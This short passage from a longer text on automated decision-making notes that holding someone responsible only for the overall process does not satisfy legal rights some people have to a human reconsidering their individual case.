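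This arrangement works less well for decisions about people. The law sometimes entitles a person to have a human reconsider their own case, and making someone responsible only for the overall process doesn't satisfy that requirement.
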